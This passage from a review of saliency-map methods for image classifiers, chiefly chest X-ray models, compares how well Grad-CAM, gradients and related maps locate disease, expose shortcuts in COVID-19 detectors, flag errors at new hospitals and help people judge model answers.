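Grad-CAM, the coarse map from an internal layer, generally did best, but its average overlap with the standard was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was nearly 30% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, but the brightest pixel of its map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. For two of the ten findings, the maps overlapped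 with the standard better than the radiologists' outlines did.

The study provides some evidence on averaging, although it did not include plain gradients. Its main results come from an ensemble of 30 networks. The ensemble's maps overlapped more with the standard than those of the best single network for all ten findings, and had a higher hit rate for six. Part of this gain may come from the ensemble classifying images better, so the result does not isolate the effect of averaging on the maps.

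Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods, including plain gradients. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in one set of 10,675 chest X-rays and pneumonia in another of 14,863. Both sets had marked regions showing where the disease is. The table shows how often a random pixel inside a marked region had a higher map value than a random pixel outside it. A map of random numbers would score 0.50. XRAI, one of the methods, uses Integrated Gradients to score whole regions instead of single pixels.

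| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| XRAI | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Average of the marked regions from other patients | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The map in the fourth row is an average that is the same for every patient, yet it located disease better than a plain gradient map computed from the patient's own X-ray. The comparison slightly favors the average, because it contains information about location that the classifier never received. The plain gradient maps still located disease better than maps from a network with random weights.

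Arun and colleagues also used structural similarity to compare maps from separately trained networks. Plain gradient maps from two networks of the same design had a similarity below 0.5 in both sets of X-rays. For two networks of different designs, the similarity on the collapsed-lung set was 0.17, the lowest of the eight methods. Two networks trained to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.98, but most of each outline image is blank, which by itself raises the similarity. When the researchers scrambled the weights, plain gradients narrowly failed the test on one set and passed it on the other.

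*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* compares saliency maps for a network that classifies tumours in brain scans. It describes the maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad as particularly coarse and noisy, a judgment made by eye.

A saliency map can differ from a radiologist's markings and still correctly show what the network used. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can recognise treated patients by the tube, much of which may lie outside the region the radiologist marked. A map that correctly highlights the tube would then get a low score. Saporta and colleagues likewise say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is responsible for poor localisation.

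A saliency map can miss a cancer because it fails to show what the classifier uses, or because the classifier ignores the cancer. Researchers can tell which by testing the classifier as well as the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) does this for mammograms, where dense tissue can make a cancer harder to see. It compares Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (covering parts of the image) with outlines of individual lesions. It also checks whether the maps mark the pixels the classifier uses, and whether the classifier relies on the lesion at all.

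### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

A saliency map that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray can be the most useful to someone auditing a model. Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that these networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. Often all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and all those without it from another, so a network could get the right answer from any visible difference between the collections.

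The three researchers trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Accuracy fell by half, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' own computer science school at the University of Washington. Saliency maps then showed that the networks responded to the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes as well as the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

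Besides the maps, the team used generative networks to transform X-rays, and Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they also edited images by hand. Editing is a stronger test of a suspected shortcut than a map, because if moving a marker from one X-ray to another changes the prediction, the network depends on the marker, whatever the map looks like. The maps helped the team choose what to edit. Janizek also warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only across many, so an auditor who looks at a few maps could easily miss them.

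This audit began with a suspected shortcut and a large drop in accuracy. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal such shortcuts by planting artificial cues in training images, so they knew which networks relied on them. They found saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially for cues with no distinct location, such as a blurred background. Some maps also made it look as if a network used a cue when it did not. The COVID-19 markers were an easier case because a letter in the corner of an X-ray is compact and obviously unrelated to the lungs.

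### Maps as a warning of errors

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether saliency maps could help a hospital identify a classifier's wrong answers. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then applied them to new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks marked as present were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

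For each reported finding, the researchers computed a Grad-CAM map and measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that lies in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, $E$ is 1.5. A useless score would be higher for a correct finding than for a false alarm 50% of the time. For the convolutional network, $E$ was higher for the correct finding 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for reporting a finding, was higher for the correct finding 65%, 61% and 69% of the time.

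Combining $E$ with confidence did not improve error detection. The researchers fitted the combination on NIH patients and applied it at all three sites. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point at any site, for either network. In Hanoi the combination made the convolutional network's error detection 2 points worse. Maps more concentrated on the chest were associated slightly more often with false alarms at the NIH, but with correct findings in Hanoi, so the combination fitted at the NIH used $E$ in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably reflects differences in which diseases the network reported at each site. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites for the convolutional network.

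The structure of the network explains why a Grad-CAM map has little to add. The last convolutional layer of this network produces $K$ channels $A_k(u,v)$ on a grid of $H \times W = 10 \times 10$ cells. The network averages each channel over the grid and computes the logit as a weighted sum:

$$z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v).$$

The derivative of $z$ with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is therefore $w_k/(HW)$, the same everywhere on the grid. Grad-CAM uses these derivatives as weights for the channels, so before it removes negative values its map is

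$$L(u,v) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k(u,v), \qquad \sum_{u,v} L(u,v) = z - b.$$

The cells of the map sum to the logit minus a constant, so the map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding.

This test is large and careful, but it covers only one narrow use of the maps. Concentration on the chest is a crude summary of a map, since a doctor might also notice that it highlights the wrong part of a lung. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the false alarms on the NIH images were probably real findings. The study's results on whether maps locate disease are much like those of Saporta and colleagues. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline 58% of the time for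 the convolutional network and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists.

Moving the convolutional network to a new hospital also caused it to miss cases, an error that maps shown only beside reported findings could not reveal. With the threshold chosen at the NIH, the network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked patients reasonably well. Choosing a new threshold on local X-rays would address this problem directly.

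### Can people judge a model's answer from its map?

Chapagai and colleagues did not show their maps to readers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested heat maps on 320 members of the public, using ordinary photographs. Each person saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. Some people saw only this information, while others also saw a heat map or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

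The researchers tested three kinds of heat map. The first was Grad-CAM, and the second was extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the network's score. The third came from a separate network trained to find the most prominent object in any photograph, so it contained no information about the classifier. The researchers had also planned to test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful.

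| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The table gives the average share of correct decisions. The test was deliberately made up of one-third photographs the network had labelled correctly, one-third it had got wrong, and one-third that had been altered to fool it. A person who rejected every label would have been right about two-thirds of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds. Heat maps made no significant difference on everyday photographs, and extremal perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds.

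Heat maps did help under more realistic conditions. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, giving easy and hard cases the weight they have in practice. For everyday photographs, a rule that automatically accepted or rejected labels by confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. People beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points with all three kinds of heat map, including the one that ignored the classifier. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from drawing attention to the object, not from explaining the network. On dog breeds, people with heat maps did worse than the automatic rule, while people who saw similar photographs did slightly better.

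The researchers repeated the everyday-photograph test with 11 machine learning experts. Those who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time. Each group had only five or six people, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that expertise makes heat maps more useful. Nguyen and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from face photographs.

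*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 studies, with 50 participants each, to examine how maps and other explanations affect trust. The studies covered four kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the answer was right. They believed 72% of the correct answers and 67% of the wrong ones. If half the answers had been wrong, their judgments would have been right about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. For everyday objects, participants believed 71% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones, which would make their judgments right about 58% of the time under the same assumption.

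Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what one is shown. In their main task, participants therefore compared four maps for the same photograph, each made for a different possible answer, and picked the correct answer. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants succeeded 71% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, so the maps gave them some useful information. When the network was wrong, they succeeded only 26% of the time, but they could pick out the network's own answer 54% of the time. A map that describes the network should have this effect, leading people towards the network's answer whether or not it is correct.

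*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* on the grounds that people cannot reliably give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This matters less for the task with four maps, where participants chose one answer. A more serious limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that the participants were online workers, not bird experts. Across all the studies, the workers still valued explanations enough that they would prefer a model without them only if it were 6 to 11% more accurate, depending on the risk.

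Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether people learn anything general about a network from its maps. According to Kim and colleagues, participants first studied examples of the network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new images without explanations, so they couldn't read the answer off the map. The benefit varied widely across the three settings tested, so a map that helps people understand one network may not help with another.

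Localisation scores are a poor guide to any of these benefits. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of −0.12 to 0.22 between three such scores and people's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. A map that scores better against radiologists' outlines may therefore still not help a radiologist.

### Doctors as readers

Doctors know far more about X-rays than online workers know about birds, so they might use maps better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports one favourable result. Three radiologists examined 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which cut errors per reader from about 30 to about one, and their reading time fell by roughly a quarter. But part of the gain could come from seeing the same scans a second time,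 and the study had no group that looked twice without maps.

Comparisons that isolate the map's effect have been less favourable. Arun and colleagues cite a study of doctors grading eye disease in people with diabetes, in which adding a saliency map did not improve on showing the model's prediction alone. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to their decisions.

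More recent work has mostly collected doctors' opinions. For *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists commented on five saliency maps for a muscle disease. A few called individual maps meaningful or fairly useful, but most complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiology residents understood a classifier's decisions significantly better from counterfactual images than from other explanations such as saliency maps. Counterfactual images show how a scan would have to change to get a different answer. In another study in the survey, with 16 medical professionals, traditional colour schemes for the heat maps led to more accurate diagnoses and greater confidence, so the way a map is displayed can affect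 a diagnosis even when its values stay the same.

Opinions can also be too favourable. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung disease, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the rating cannot show whether maps of wrong answers look less plausible. The results from *HIVE* and from the three hospital sites suggest that they often look about as good. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights.

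None of these trials showed readers a map averaged over draws of a model's weights, or a map with its uncertain parts marked, and no such trial appears to have been published. The closest is an experiment by Shen and Huang, described by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people used SmoothGrad maps and two other kinds to guess which wrong label a network had given. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image instead of draws of the weights. Averaging over networks might remove enough noise to make gradient maps usable in a trial like the one that had to drop them. It could also make the maps of wrong answers more convincing, and testing for that would require a trial that includes wrong answers.
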